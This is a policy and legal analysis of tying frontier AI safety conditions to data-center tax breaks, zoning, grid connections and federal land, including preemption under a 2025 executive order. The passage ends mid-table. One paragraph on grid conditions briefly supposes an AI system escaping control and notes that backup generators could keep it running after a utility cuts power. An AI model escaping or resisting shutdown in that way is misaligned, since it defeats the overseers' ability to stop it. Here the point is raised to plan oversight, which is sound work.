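The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a more generous bargain soon after Biden signed his order. It called for "Special Compute Zones", where the federal government would help companies build AI clusters of at least five gigawatts, each a group of connected computers that can work on the same task. In return, the companies would have to protect their models from the most capable attackers, such as state-backed hackers.

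IFP argues that competing AI developers have reason to spend too little on security, especially if they expect their rivals to do the same. Strong security costs money and slows a company's work, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on the public. If every company that wants fast access to power has to meet the same security standard, the careful ones are at less of a disadvantage. The same reasoning applies to safety testing, although IFP's proposal does not cover it.

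The proposal uses speed as its incentive because electricity is a small part of an AI data center's cost. IFP put the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 for each Nvidia H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, and the electricity for each chip at about $552 a year. A chip that sits idle for a month therefore wastes about $940, more than its electricity costs for a year. These figures are for an older chip, but they show why a company might accept a costly security duty to open a few months earlier.

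IFP suggests that the government speed up construction by lending money for new power plants and exempting more activities from lengthy environmental review. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industrial production for national defense, to move turbines and transformers for data centers to the front of manufacturers' queues. Biden's order had offered land but, in IFP's view, no adequate plan for faster permits.

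The security requirements would start from existing federal standards, including the highest level of the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification for contractors, the government's strictest baseline for unclassified cloud services, and standards for software development and cryptographic hardware. IFP acknowledged that these standards would not be enough to stop the best attackers, and it wanted intelligence agencies to test the data centers' defenses and help screen employees. It also judged the security terms in Biden's order too weak.

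There is good precedent for attaching security duties to government support for infrastructure. IFP points out that a 2009 federal program for modernizing the electric grid required every recipient to have a cybersecurity plan. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, restricts recipients from expanding some kinds of production in countries such as China, and the Commerce Department can recover money from companies that break the terms. However, neither program required a company to test a product for catastrophic risks.

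IFP addressed its requirements to the "builders, operators, and users" of AI data centers. That wording would cover an AI developer that rented its computing capacity, whom the evaluation clause in Biden's order might have missed. The proposal, however, has no similar evaluation clause. Requiring protection against theft is a safety condition, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards, but it addresses only part of the risk. A company could protect a model perfectly against theft and still sell public access to it, even if the model helped users make a biological weapon.

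Protecting model weights may also be the easiest condition to win from the current administration. Trump's order already limits financial support to what is consistent with national security, and the Oak Ridge solicitation screens companies for foreign influence. Adding weight protection would be a smaller step than reviving federal model evaluations as a lease term. However, IFP's plan has a drawback for advocates who work locally. IFP suggested that the Defense Production Act might let the federal government override local zoning and state environmental rules, which would remove some of the approvals that cities and states could make conditional.

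### Conditions on a data center's electricity

Some AI safety advocates have proposed attaching similar conditions to electric grid connections. A company that wanted a very large connection would have to disclose who would use the computers and whether they would train or run frontier models. Outside auditors would check the answers. A data center that met the requirements might get power sooner, get more of it, or get better protection from cuts in an emergency.

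Utilities often wait for a building or electrical inspector to approve a site before they switch on the power. An AI safety agency could play a similar role by certifying that an AI developer had completed its tests, so the utility would not have to judge AI models itself. This partly answers the objection that grid regulators know nothing about AI, but someone would still have to create the agency and give the utility legal authority to wait for its certificate.

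Québec offers a partial precedent. Its public utility, Hydro-Québec, has a separate rate class for customers who use at least 50 kilowatts of capacity to mine cryptocurrency. It can make them cut their demand for up to 300 hours a year, and a customer that conceals its mining can face different charges. The utility therefore treats customers differently according to what they use their computers for. However, its aim is to manage scarce electricity, and mining is much easier to define than dangerous AI research.

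Other governments ration power to data centers to serve public goals. Singapore awards new data-center capacity through a competition that favors green energy, and Ireland requires new data centers to provide generating capacity. A government could add AI safety to the criteria in such a competition, much as Biden's order did for land. No country is known to have done this for power.

The advocates' more ambitious idea is to prepare to cut power to a data center if an AI system there escapes control. This would require knowing which other customers depend on the building, since the same campus might serve hospitals or banks. The emergency plan would also have to cover backup generators and private gas plants, which could keep the system running after a utility disconnected it. The disclosure rules are more modest and practical, and could help regulators find out where companies train frontier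 models.

### A moratorium with a condition for Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York have proposed halting AI data center construction until safety rules are in place. The Senate version, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would halt building and upgrading until Congress passed one or more laws on AI safety, the distribution of AI's economic gains, and the local effects of data centers.

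The safety requirement is stronger than anything in Biden's order. The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release to ensure they are safe and effective and do not threaten "the future of humanity". The new laws would also have to prevent job losses due to AI and share the wealth it creates. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive government subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could approve or reject them.

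The bill links data centers to AI safety, but only Congress can meet its condition. An AI developer could submit every model to outside testing, accept every recommendation and pay its neighbors' electric bills, and the moratorium would still stop it from building. Companies would have a strong collective reason to lobby for new laws, but they might find it cheaper to lobby for repeal. Because the moratorium would be an ordinary law, a later Congress could lift it without creating any system for approving AI models.

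Even a law that met all the requirements would not allow construction to restart unless it also expressly ended the moratorium. This protects the sponsors against a court or agency deciding that a weaker law was good enough. It also means a disagreement over job losses, for example, could delay the safety system the bill's supporters want.

One provision, which looks more like a condition on companies, would let the Energy Department make future permits depend on "compliance with this section", meaning the moratorium and its reporting rules. The department would publish quarterly reports on each data center's energy, water, noise, wages and financing. The list does not include the AI models a company trains there, so the permit power would not directly enforce model safety.

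The ban on subsidies would also stop states from offering a new data center a sales-tax exemption on condition that its tenant accept outside testing. The community veto, by contrast, would strengthen local bargaining. The two provisions make sense together if the aim is to protect residents and public budgets, but they would leave safety advocates depending on new federal laws and local votes.

The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to the ones it demands from Congress. Here, too, a government would have to act before a company could benefit.

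The bill defines an AI data center broadly. A site qualifies if it develops or runs AI models at scale, or if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has equipment for very dense or liquid-cooled computing, even if its owner does not use it for AI. That makes evasion harder, but it would also stop some projects that have little to do with frontier models. The bill has not become law.

### A tax break with a green-building condition

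Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a condition that a company could meet on its own, though it concerns the building and not the models. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026) would end bonus depreciation for equipment in an AI data center unless the data center earns a Gold or Platinum certificate under LEED, a private rating system for green buildings. Bonus depreciation is a federal tax rule that lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment at once instead of over several years.

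Bonus depreciation benefits a company by letting it take tax deductions sooner. In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt campus, the $30 billion of equipment would reduce federal tax by about $6.3 billion at the 21% corporate rate, with or without bonus depreciation. Without it, the company would spread the deductions over six tax years under the usual schedule for computers. At a discount rate of 8% a year, that delay would cost the company about $780 million. This is less than half the value of Virginia's sales-tax exemption on the same equipment, but the company could lose the federal benefit wherever in the country it built.

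The bill's structure would suit a safety condition fairly well. Like a state sales-tax exemption, the benefit goes to whoever buys the servers and is at stake again with each purchase. The tax authorities can rely on an outside body's certificate instead of inspecting the building. The bill also lets the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency approve another standard at least as strict as LEED's.

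Congress could replace the LEED green-building certificate with one showing that an AI developer had passed outside safety tests. LEED already has published criteria and years of use, while a safety certificate would need an organization that both Congress and AI developers trusted. A LEED certificate also describes a single building, but an AI developer may train a model in several data centers and run it in many more, so the law would have to say which model's test results determined the tax treatment of which servers.

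Warner's bill would require operators of data centers of 25 megawatts or more to report their water use, electricity use, backup power and emissions each year. An operator that knowingly failed to report could owe up to $100,000 a day. The bill would also cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent this reporting. These provisions do not cover AI models. Warner put access to models in a separate bill, so a company's conduct under one bill would not affect its tax break under the other.

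### State bills and the case of New York

State legislators have also kept AI safety separate from data-center approvals and incentives. The conditions that Michigan, Virginia, Texas and Washington have adopted or considered all concern the site, its power supply or its economic benefits. California's 2025 bill to certify data-center tenants separately came closest to a workable structure, but it did not use the certificate to regulate the tenants' AI models.

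The AI Now Institute's policy toolkit for states and localities follows the same pattern. It would have localities revoke a data center's permits for violations of labor standards, not for an AI developer's conduct.

New York's legislature has taken up both data centers and AI safety, but two data-center proposals from early 2026 did not include AI safety conditions. In January, Governor Hochul proposed that data centers pay more of the cost of the electricity demand they create. The next month, State Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Anna Kelles introduced a bill to stop permits for large new data centers for at least three years while state agencies studied their effects on the environment and on electric bills. Both proposals dealt with site conditions, while the RAISE Act addressed AI safety. They do not show where state law stands now.

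The RAISE Act does not tie data-center approvals or incentives to frontier AI safety conditions either. Its registration requirement applies to the AI developer, and a data center's building permit, tax treatment and grid connection do not depend on that registration. A builder could obtain all three for a data center whose future tenant had never registered.

New York could connect the two laws without writing a new safety code. A state agency that gives a data center a tax benefit could ask for proof that any frontier AI developer using the site has registered and is following its published safety framework. This would add little to the developer's existing duties, but a company that broke its framework could lose a tax benefit worth hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of a fine of at most $3 million. The state could go further and require tests that the RAISE Act leaves up to the company.

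Illinois may have a better opportunity. Its data-center exemption is closed to new agreements, and its frontier AI law takes effect in 2027. If legislators reopen the exemption after that, they could make compliance with the AI law a condition, and the state would already have a legal definition of the companies covered.

No state appears to have enacted a safety condition, although this is hard to prove. State legislatures consider many data-center bills each year, and a short clause in a budget could escape notice. Local governments are even harder to survey because they negotiate some terms in private agreements with a single builder. If a county has obtained a promise about AI models this way, it has not become a known example for others to copy.

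## Do states and localities have the legal power to impose safety conditions?

A state legislature can probably attach a safety condition to a tax exemption, but a zoning board, environmental agency or utility commission probably cannot attach one to its own approvals unless a legislature first gives it the authority. Most of that difference comes from state law, which sets the purposes for which each body may act. The federal Constitution also limits all of them, mainly by protecting speech.

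The answer also depends on the wording. Suppose each body adopted this sentence: "The AI developer using this site must publish and follow a safety framework and allow outside testing." The developer would then have three separate duties: to publish a document, to run its business according to that document, and to let outsiders examine its models. A court might uphold some of these duties and strike down others.

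### Zoning boards and the use of land

A state legislature can pass any law that the state or federal constitution does not forbid. Agencies and local boards have only the powers that a constitution or statute gives them. An opponent of a safety condition in a zoning permit can therefore win by showing that no law authorizes it, while an opponent of the same condition in a tax statute must show that it violates the state or federal constitution.

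Zoning laws give boards some power to impose conditions. *Local Zoning Ordinance Options for CUPs After 2017 Wis Act 67* (2017) quotes Wisconsin statutes, modeled on a standard zoning act, that let boards grant exceptions subject to "appropriate conditions and safeguards". The exceptions must also be in harmony with the ordinance's general purpose, and zoning mainly exists to keep neighboring uses of land compatible. That requirement makes it harder to read the quoted words as covering AI testing, though they might if read alone. Since 2017, Wisconsin has also required substantial evidence for the conditions in a conditional use permit, and speculation does not count. A city would struggle to meet that standard with predictions about models that nobody has trained yet.

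Courts often say that zoning may regulate how land is used, but not who uses it. New York's highest court relied on that principle in *Dexter v. Town Board* (1975), which concerned a rezoning that only one named company could use. In *St. Onge v. Donovan*, Judge Alexander (1988) applied it to two more disputes. In the first, a town had allowed a real estate office in a residential area, but only for the original applicants. The court struck that limit because it concerned the occupant. In the second, a town approved an auto repair shop on condition that its owner close another shop and keep no more than two customers' cars outside. The court struck the demand to close the other shop, which stood on different land, but upheld the limit on cars, which affected the neighborhood.

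The sample condition avoids one of these problems because it would apply to any AI developer that rented the building, but it would probably still fail. The court also held that boards may not regulate the details of how a business operates, and how a company tests an AI model is such a detail. A safety framework would also cover models the company trains in other states, so the city would be using one site to control conduct at another, as the town tried to do with the second repair shop.

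The remedy in that case is another problem for advocates, because the court removed the invalid terms but left the approvals in place. A builder in New York could accept a safety condition, sue before the deadline, and keep the permit without the condition.

A New Hampshire court took a position similar to New York's in *Vlahos Realty Co. v. Little Boar's Head District* (1958), objecting to an annual permit that belonged only to whoever was running the premises that year. This is a problem for AI safety conditions, because an annual permit for each tenant would be an obvious way to keep testing requirements up to date.

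Michigan's statute offers advocates better language. According to Michigan State University Extension's *Zoning approvals are limited as to what conditions can be imposed*, a condition on a special use permit must be designed to protect health, safety and welfare, including that of "the community as a whole". A city could argue that its residents are part of the public that a dangerous model might harm. But the condition must also be necessary to meet the purpose of the zoning rules and relate to standards already in the local ordinance. The city would first have to write AI safety into its ordinance, and then persuade a court that AI safety belongs in a zoning ordinance.

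The best argument for local power is that frontier AI training is a hazardous activity, like making explosives or handling dangerous microbes. Cities already regulate some laboratory work. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted an ordinance that established safety rules and local oversight for recombinant DNA research at its universities. A city could similarly define a frontier training center as a special use and require safeguards.

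The comparison is imperfect because Cambridge feared that something might escape from a laboratory into the surrounding streets, whereas a model trained outside a small city is about as dangerous to people a thousand miles away as to the city's residents. The city would have a stronger case for requiring locks, guards and other physical protection against the theft of model weights than for requiring tests of whether the model helps users make weapons.

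### Environmental agencies and utility commissions

State environmental agencies have less discretion than zoning boards because they judge permit applications against pollution standards. Environmental reviews can cover a broader range of a project's effects, but in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a federal review did not have to consider residents' fear of another accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The justices reasoned that the risk of an accident is not itself an effect on the physical environment. State review laws can be broader, but advocates would still have to connect a model's abilities to the air, water or land around the data center.

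Utility commissions often have a mandate to act in the "public interest", but that may not give them the power to impose AI safety conditions. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected a similarly broad reading of a federal commission's mandate. Civil rights groups had asked the commission to forbid job discrimination by the utilities it regulated. The Court held that the commission could address discrimination only so far as it affected matters the commission was responsible for, such as the rates customers paid.

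State commissions act under their own statutes, so the case does not bind them, but a state court could easily reason the same way. Under that reasoning, a commission might require safeguards against an AI system that could make a data center's power use swing dangerously, but it could not require tests of whether the system would help with biological weapons. Utilities also generally have a duty to serve customers without unreasonable discrimination, and an AI developer willing to pay for its power could invoke that duty.

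### A legislature's greater freedom over taxes

A legislature can grant tax breaks only to data centers whose tenants meet certain safety standards, without having to show that AI safety is a land-use or electricity problem. Martin Siegel, an energy lawyer interviewed in Bloomberg Government's *States Move Cautiously to Rein in Booming Data Center Buildout* (2026), thought that voluntary incentive programs were more likely to survive a lawsuit than mandates, because governments routinely put conditions on tax relief.

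Another lawyer, Arjun Ramadevanahalli, told Bloomberg Government that a law aimed narrowly at one industry could give that industry grounds to sue. The federal risk seems modest, because courts generally uphold a tax distinction under the Equal Protection Clause if a legislature could have had a rational reason for it. Preventing mass casualties is a rational reason to treat frontier AI developers differently from other companies. Some state constitutions have stricter rules on uniform taxation, which drafters would also need to check.

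A governor acting alone has less power to impose conditions. In February 2026, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania announced standards for data centers that want the state's full support, including faster permitting and access to tax credits. The standards covered energy supply, community engagement and local hiring. A governor can use such standards to set priorities for staff, but cannot add a new eligibility rule to a tax credit unless the statute allows the executive branch to do so.

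### Home rule

Cities have broader powers in some states than in others. In states that follow Dillon's rule, including Virginia, courts read local powers narrowly and resolve doubts against the locality. That helps explain why Virginia's legislative auditor wanted localities to have express authority to set noise limits. Home-rule states give some or all of their cities general authority over local affairs, so those cities don't need a specific statute for each thing they do.

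Home rule would help a city pass an ordinance like Cambridge's, but it usually covers only local matters and gives way to conflicting state law. In California, SB 53 preempts local laws adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier AI developers manage catastrophic risk. A court would probably see a permit term that regulates the same thing as a way around the statute, especially if the city put it in every data-center permit, though the city might argue that one term in one permit is not a law.

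State legislatures can also take away localities' bargaining power. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports that some states are restricting the grounds on which localities may reject permits. A city that cannot reject a project over AI safety cannot use the permit to bargain for a safety commitment.

### Promises to companies that already have exemptions

The Constitution's Contracts Clause limits a state's power to change deals it has already made. Courts ask whether a new law substantially impairs a contract and, if so, whether the law is a reasonable way to serve a significant public purpose. Courts are more suspicious when a state rewrites its own financial obligations, as the Supreme Court explained in *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977).

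Virginia is in a fairly strong position because its standard agreement automatically incorporates later changes to the exemption statute. A company that signed it would struggle to argue that the state promised never to change the rules. The company could still argue that the clause covers ordinary changes, such as a new job target, but not a duty to open its AI models to outsiders. The state would reduce this risk by applying the duty only to future server purchases and not trying to recover tax saved under the old terms. In states whose agreements promise fixed terms, advocates would do better to wait for new agreements.

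### Permit conditions as exactions

Even a local government with power under state law must respect property rights. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when a government takes private property. The Supreme Court has developed a special rule for permits, because officials could otherwise withhold a permit until the owner gave up the property without compensation.

In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the commission let a couple replace their beach house only if the public could walk across their beach. The commission was concerned that the larger house would block views of the ocean from the road. The Court found no "essential nexus" between the lost view and the right to walk on the beach. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), a city would let a store owner expand her store only if she gave up part of her land for flood control and a bicycle path. The Court found that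 these demands were related to the effects of a bigger store, but that the city had not shown they were roughly proportional to those effects.

In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court later extended the rule to demands for money. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a case about a $23,420 traffic fee for a manufactured home, it held that the rule also applies when a legislative body sets the demand for everyone. A county therefore cannot avoid the rule by moving a demand from an individual permit into an ordinance.

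Most of the sample condition is probably not an exaction. The rule applies to demands that would amount to a taking if the government ordered them directly. A requirement to publish a framework and follow it regulates conduct, as a noise limit does, and takes no land or money.

It is less clear whether governments can require outside testing. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organizers onto their land. The Court treated safety inspections differently when governments reasonably require them in return for a permit. Testers who query a model over the internet would not enter anyone's land, but they might learn trade secrets, which can also be property. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected a trade-secret claim of this kind in *Pharmaceutical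 Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), which concerned an Oregon law that makes drug companies report how they set prices. The companies had challenged the whole law, so an AI developer could still argue that a particular test took its property by exposing a particular secret. Confidentiality rules for testers would weaken that argument.

Requiring the builder to pay for the tests would look most like an exaction. In *Koontz*, the agency asked a landowner to pay for work on public wetlands miles from his property, and the Court treated this as a demand for money tied to his land.

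If a court applied the rule, a city could argue that the link is perfect, because the condition asks each AI developer to reduce only the risk that its own models create. The builder would answer that the risk comes from the model, not the building, and that the developer could train the same model in another county. The builder has the better argument, because *Dolan* requires the city to make an individual finding about the project's effects, and a planning department could hardly estimate how much one campus adds to the chance of a catastrophe.

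### Compelled speech

The duty to publish is the most vulnerable part of the sample condition, even in a state tax law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts use when a government makes a company speak:

- Strict scrutiny is the default. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
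- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising. It allows the government to require factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement reasonably relates to a substantial interest and is not unduly burdensome.

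The standard a court applies often decides the case, and recent rulings have made it harder to predict which standard that will be. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient standard to California's requirement that pregnancy centers opposed to abortion provide notices about state services, including abortion. Companies have since argued that many kinds of factual disclosures are controversial. As Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, courts have struck down cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts also disagree about the chance that AI models will cause mass deaths.

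Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 pose a problem for any state planning to require safety frameworks. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech, misinformation and similar content. The court accepted that a state might require companies to publish their existing policies, but objected to making them explain their views on politically charged categories that the state had chosen. In the second case, it blocked a law that required online businesses to produce reports similar to safety frameworks, describing the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce those risks.

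The same court made a similar distinction in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But it held that the state likely violated the First Amendment by requiring reports on financial risks from climate change and on emissions elsewhere in a company's supply chain. By analogy, requiring an AI developer to publish the results of specified tests would be legally safer for a state than requiring it to publish its opinion about the danger.

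Courts elsewhere may be more lenient. In August 2026, John Cronan, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed X's challenge to a New York law on content-moderation disclosures (Stempel, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X challenging New York hate speech*). Cronan compared the disclosures to calorie counts. He reasoned that Burger King uses its judgment to choose a menu, but the number of calories in a meal is still a fact. On that view, a safety framework might count as a factual account of what a company does, even though the company had to use its judgment to write it.

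The most relevant AI case is still open. California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the state from enforcing it. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. His order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes at length, treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models. But he applied the intermediate standard instead of the lenient one and thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning in the end. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

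One argument from California's supporters in that case also works fairly well for safety frameworks. *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (Harrow and Rashkovich, 2026) compares the summaries to ingredient labels. Each company writes its own disclosure and can add whatever explanation it likes, so the brief argues that the state does not dictate what the company says. The brief also cites a frontier AI framework that xAI published in December 2025, which makes it harder for the company to call such documents an impossible burden.

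Requiring developers to disclose a safety framework is still harder to defend than requiring a list of data sources. A hospital choosing an AI model might want to know how its maker tests for dangerous abilities, but the main beneficiaries of the disclosure are people who will never buy the model. The more a state justifies disclosure as protecting bystanders, the less the disclosure looks like information for a commercial transaction. In a related challenge to Oregon's price-reporting law, the drug industry's trade group argues in its Supreme Court reply brief that a forced account of internal decisions does not describe the terms of a sale (PhRMA, 2026). That argument bears on safety frameworks because they are largely accounts of internal decisions.

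The Supreme Court may take that case and change the rules nationwide. In June 2026, it asked for the federal government's views on whether to hear it, which Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, calls a sign of interest. Another AI ruling from 2026 matters less here because it involved political mailers, which receive much stronger protection than statements about a product. A federal judge held that Montana could not enforce its law on AI-generated images against a former lawmaker and his political committee (O'Neil, 2026, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*).

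The other two duties, testing a model and following a safety procedure, carry less First Amendment risk because they are mostly conduct, and governments routinely regulate dangerous conduct. A state that wanted to limit this risk could require outside testing and ask for the dates and results, without requiring any discussion of how likely a catastrophe is.

### Speech conditions on public money

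Attaching a speech requirement to a tax exemption that companies can refuse helps a state argue that it is not forcing anyone to speak, but the requirement may still be unconstitutional. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled for veterans whom California had denied a property-tax exemption because they would not declare that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. The Court reasoned that denying someone a tax exemption because of their speech in effect penalizes them for it.

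The modern test comes from *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had limited certain grants for fighting HIV and AIDS to organizations with a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement, explaining that a government may decide what its money pays for but may not use the money to control a recipient's speech outside the program.

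An AI developer would say that the sample condition does that, because the state is subsidizing servers in one building while the framework would cover every model the company makes. The state's best answer is that its program pays for safely run AI data centers, and that describing safety practices, unlike the policy on prostitution, does not require anyone to profess a belief. The state could strengthen this answer by covering only models that the company trains or runs on the tax-exempt servers, much as Biden's order did for models on federal land.

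The rule on funding conditions matters only if a court would strike down a law requiring the same disclosure directly. If the state can require the disclosure directly, it can also ask for it in return for money.

### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state business or burden interstate trade too heavily. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. A company might use it to challenge the sample condition because, even if only one state adopted the condition, it would change how the company builds models for the whole country.

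The argument that a state safety condition is unconstitutional because of its effects in other states became weaker after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though almost all of its pork came from other states. Producers said the law would force farms across the country to change. The Supreme Court upheld it and refused to treat laws with strong effects in other states as nearly always unconstitutional. The justices disagreed about how courts should weigh a law's burdens against its local benefits, so a company could still argue that a safety condition burdens interstate commerce far more than it benefits the state. That argument would be difficult to make against a condition attached to a tax exemption the company was free to decline.

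Discrimination against out-of-state businesses is the bigger legal risk, but a state can avoid it. A legislature that wants local jobs might require testers to have an office in the state, or offer easier terms to AI developers based there. Either could make an otherwise defensible condition unconstitutional.

States have more freedom when they act as buyers or sellers, under what courts call the market-participant exception, but this exception does not cover tax breaks. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down Maine's more generous property-tax exemption for charities that mainly served Maine residents. The Court held that granting a tax exemption is not the same as taking part in a market.

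A state that leased its own land to a data center would be a market participant, but the market-participant exception would not cover every condition in the lease. In *South-Central Timber Development v. Wunnicke* (1984), Alaska sold timber from state land and required buyers to process it in the state. Four justices concluded that Alaska was a seller of timber and could not use the sale to control the separate business of processing it. An AI developer could similarly argue that a landlord may control the land but not the models that leave it. The state would have a stronger claim to the exception as a customer setting safety terms for AI models that it buys. A condition that treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike, and does not burden trade excessively, does not need the exception. The exception does not protect a state against a First Amendment claim.

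### The approvals ranked by legal risk

The ranking below runs from the least to the most legal risk for the sample condition. It leaves aside whether federal law could override the states.

| Approval | Legal risk | Main problem | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| State sales-tax exemption, new agreements | Lowest | Compelled speech | Asking for facts and tests instead of opinions about risk |
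| State sales-tax exemption, existing agreements | Low to moderate | Contract claims, as well as compelled speech | Applying the duty only to future purchases |
| Local property-tax abatement | Moderate | A city may lack power to add its own criteria | A state law that lets cities set safety terms |
| Rezoning or conditional use permit | High | Zoning regulates land use, not a tenant's business | Express state authority, or physical-security terms only |
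| Large-load interconnection | High | The commission's job is electricity | A statute that orders the condition |
| Air and water permits | Highest | Pollution standards leave little discretion | A new statute, probably outside the pollution laws |

The top and bottom of the ranking are more certain than the middle. A rezoning ranks slightly above a grid connection because elected officials can often refuse a rezoning for broad policy reasons, and a builder may offer terms that the officials could not demand. A voluntary offer makes a lawsuit less likely, but it does not give a city powers it lacks under state law.

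A legally doubtful condition may also survive because nobody challenges it. Lawyers told Bloomberg Government that suing over state rules would slow data-center projects when their builders care most about getting power quickly. A builder might therefore accept such a condition, but its tenant, the AI developer, could be less willing because it would have to open its models to testers.

A legislature can prepare for such a lawsuit by stating that the tax exemption ends for new purchases if a court strikes down the safety condition. A company that won its case would then lose the exemption on those purchases, unlike the New York landowners, who kept their permits without the challenged condition.

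## Could the federal government override state safety conditions?

Congress could override a state safety condition by passing a law, but had not done so by early December 2026. The president cannot cancel one with an executive order, although federal agencies can sue a state or threaten to withhold grants from it. The main legal danger is therefore a future federal statute. Whether a condition survived would depend on the statute's wording and on whether courts saw the condition as a rule about data centers or about AI models.

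### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute, for example by forbidding states to enforce laws on some subject. It is implied when Congress has not mentioned state law but a court concludes that the two cannot coexist. A court may reach that conclusion because Congress regulated the subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states, because a company cannot obey both laws at once, or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

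An AI developer would currently have a weak argument for implied preemption, because Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI safety. If a state required a company to let outsiders test its models, the company could comply without breaking any federal rule.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It has the force of law only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president the power to issue it, and no statute lets the president cancel state AI laws. Agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but only within the powers Congress has given them. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the Federal Communications Commission could not bar states from adopting their own net-neutrality rules, because the commission had disclaimed the authority to impose such rules itself.

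### The December 2025 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order, published as Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Until Congress passes one, it directs agencies to act against the state laws that the administration considers most onerous:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy.
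- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of onerous state laws, including any that may force AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- States on that list would lose access to some of the remaining money in a federal program for extending high-speed internet. Other agencies had to consider whether they could withhold discretionary grants from states that pass such laws, unless those states agree not to enforce them.
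- The Federal Communications Commission's chairman had to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The task force still has to win in court, and the order gives it no new legal grounds. Even before the order, the Justice Department could argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. In April 2026 the department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination that the order criticizes. The department argued mainly that the law violated equal protection, so the case offers little guidance on preemption.

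The funding threat could work even if a state would probably win a lawsuit, because a governor might drop a safety condition to protect a broadband grant. However, federal agencies need authority from Congress to attach new conditions to grants, and the order itself limits the broadband penalty to what federal law allows. Advocates want states to use much the same method on AI developers, by attaching safety conditions to data-center approvals and incentives.

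### The exception for data centers

Section 8 of the order tells two White House advisers to draft a legislative proposal that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. The order bars them from proposing to preempt "otherwise lawful" state AI laws on several subjects, including child safety, state governments' own use of AI, and "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms".

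The exception limits only the proposal, so the task force could still sue over a data-center law, and the Commerce Department could still put one on its list, without violating section 8. The exception does not bind Congress either. The phrase about permitting reforms is unclear, but it probably lets the advisers propose general permitting rules that override state ones. For example, a federal deadline for permits could stop a county from delaying a project until its tenant signed a safety commitment.

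A state could still make a reasonable argument that its safety condition falls within the exception. The words "relating to" are broad, and a condition in a sales-tax exemption for servers is part of a data-center law. The exception covers AI "compute" (computing power) as well as infrastructure, which suggests it extends beyond water pipes and building codes to some rules about what companies do with their chips.

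The opposing argument is that this reading would make preemption pointless. California could copy SB 53 into its tax code, apply it to every company that claims a data-center tax break, and call it an infrastructure law. Courts would probably look at what the condition makes a company do. They could ask whether the duty would still make sense if the company trained its models somewhere else. Testing whether a model helps users make biological weapons would still make sense, unlike guarding the data center's servers.

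| Term in a data-center law | Likely classification | Risk if Congress bars state rules on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and access controls for servers that hold model weights | Data-center infrastructure | Low |
| Reports on who uses the computing capacity and how much they use for training | Mixed, with a fair argument under "AI compute" | Moderate |
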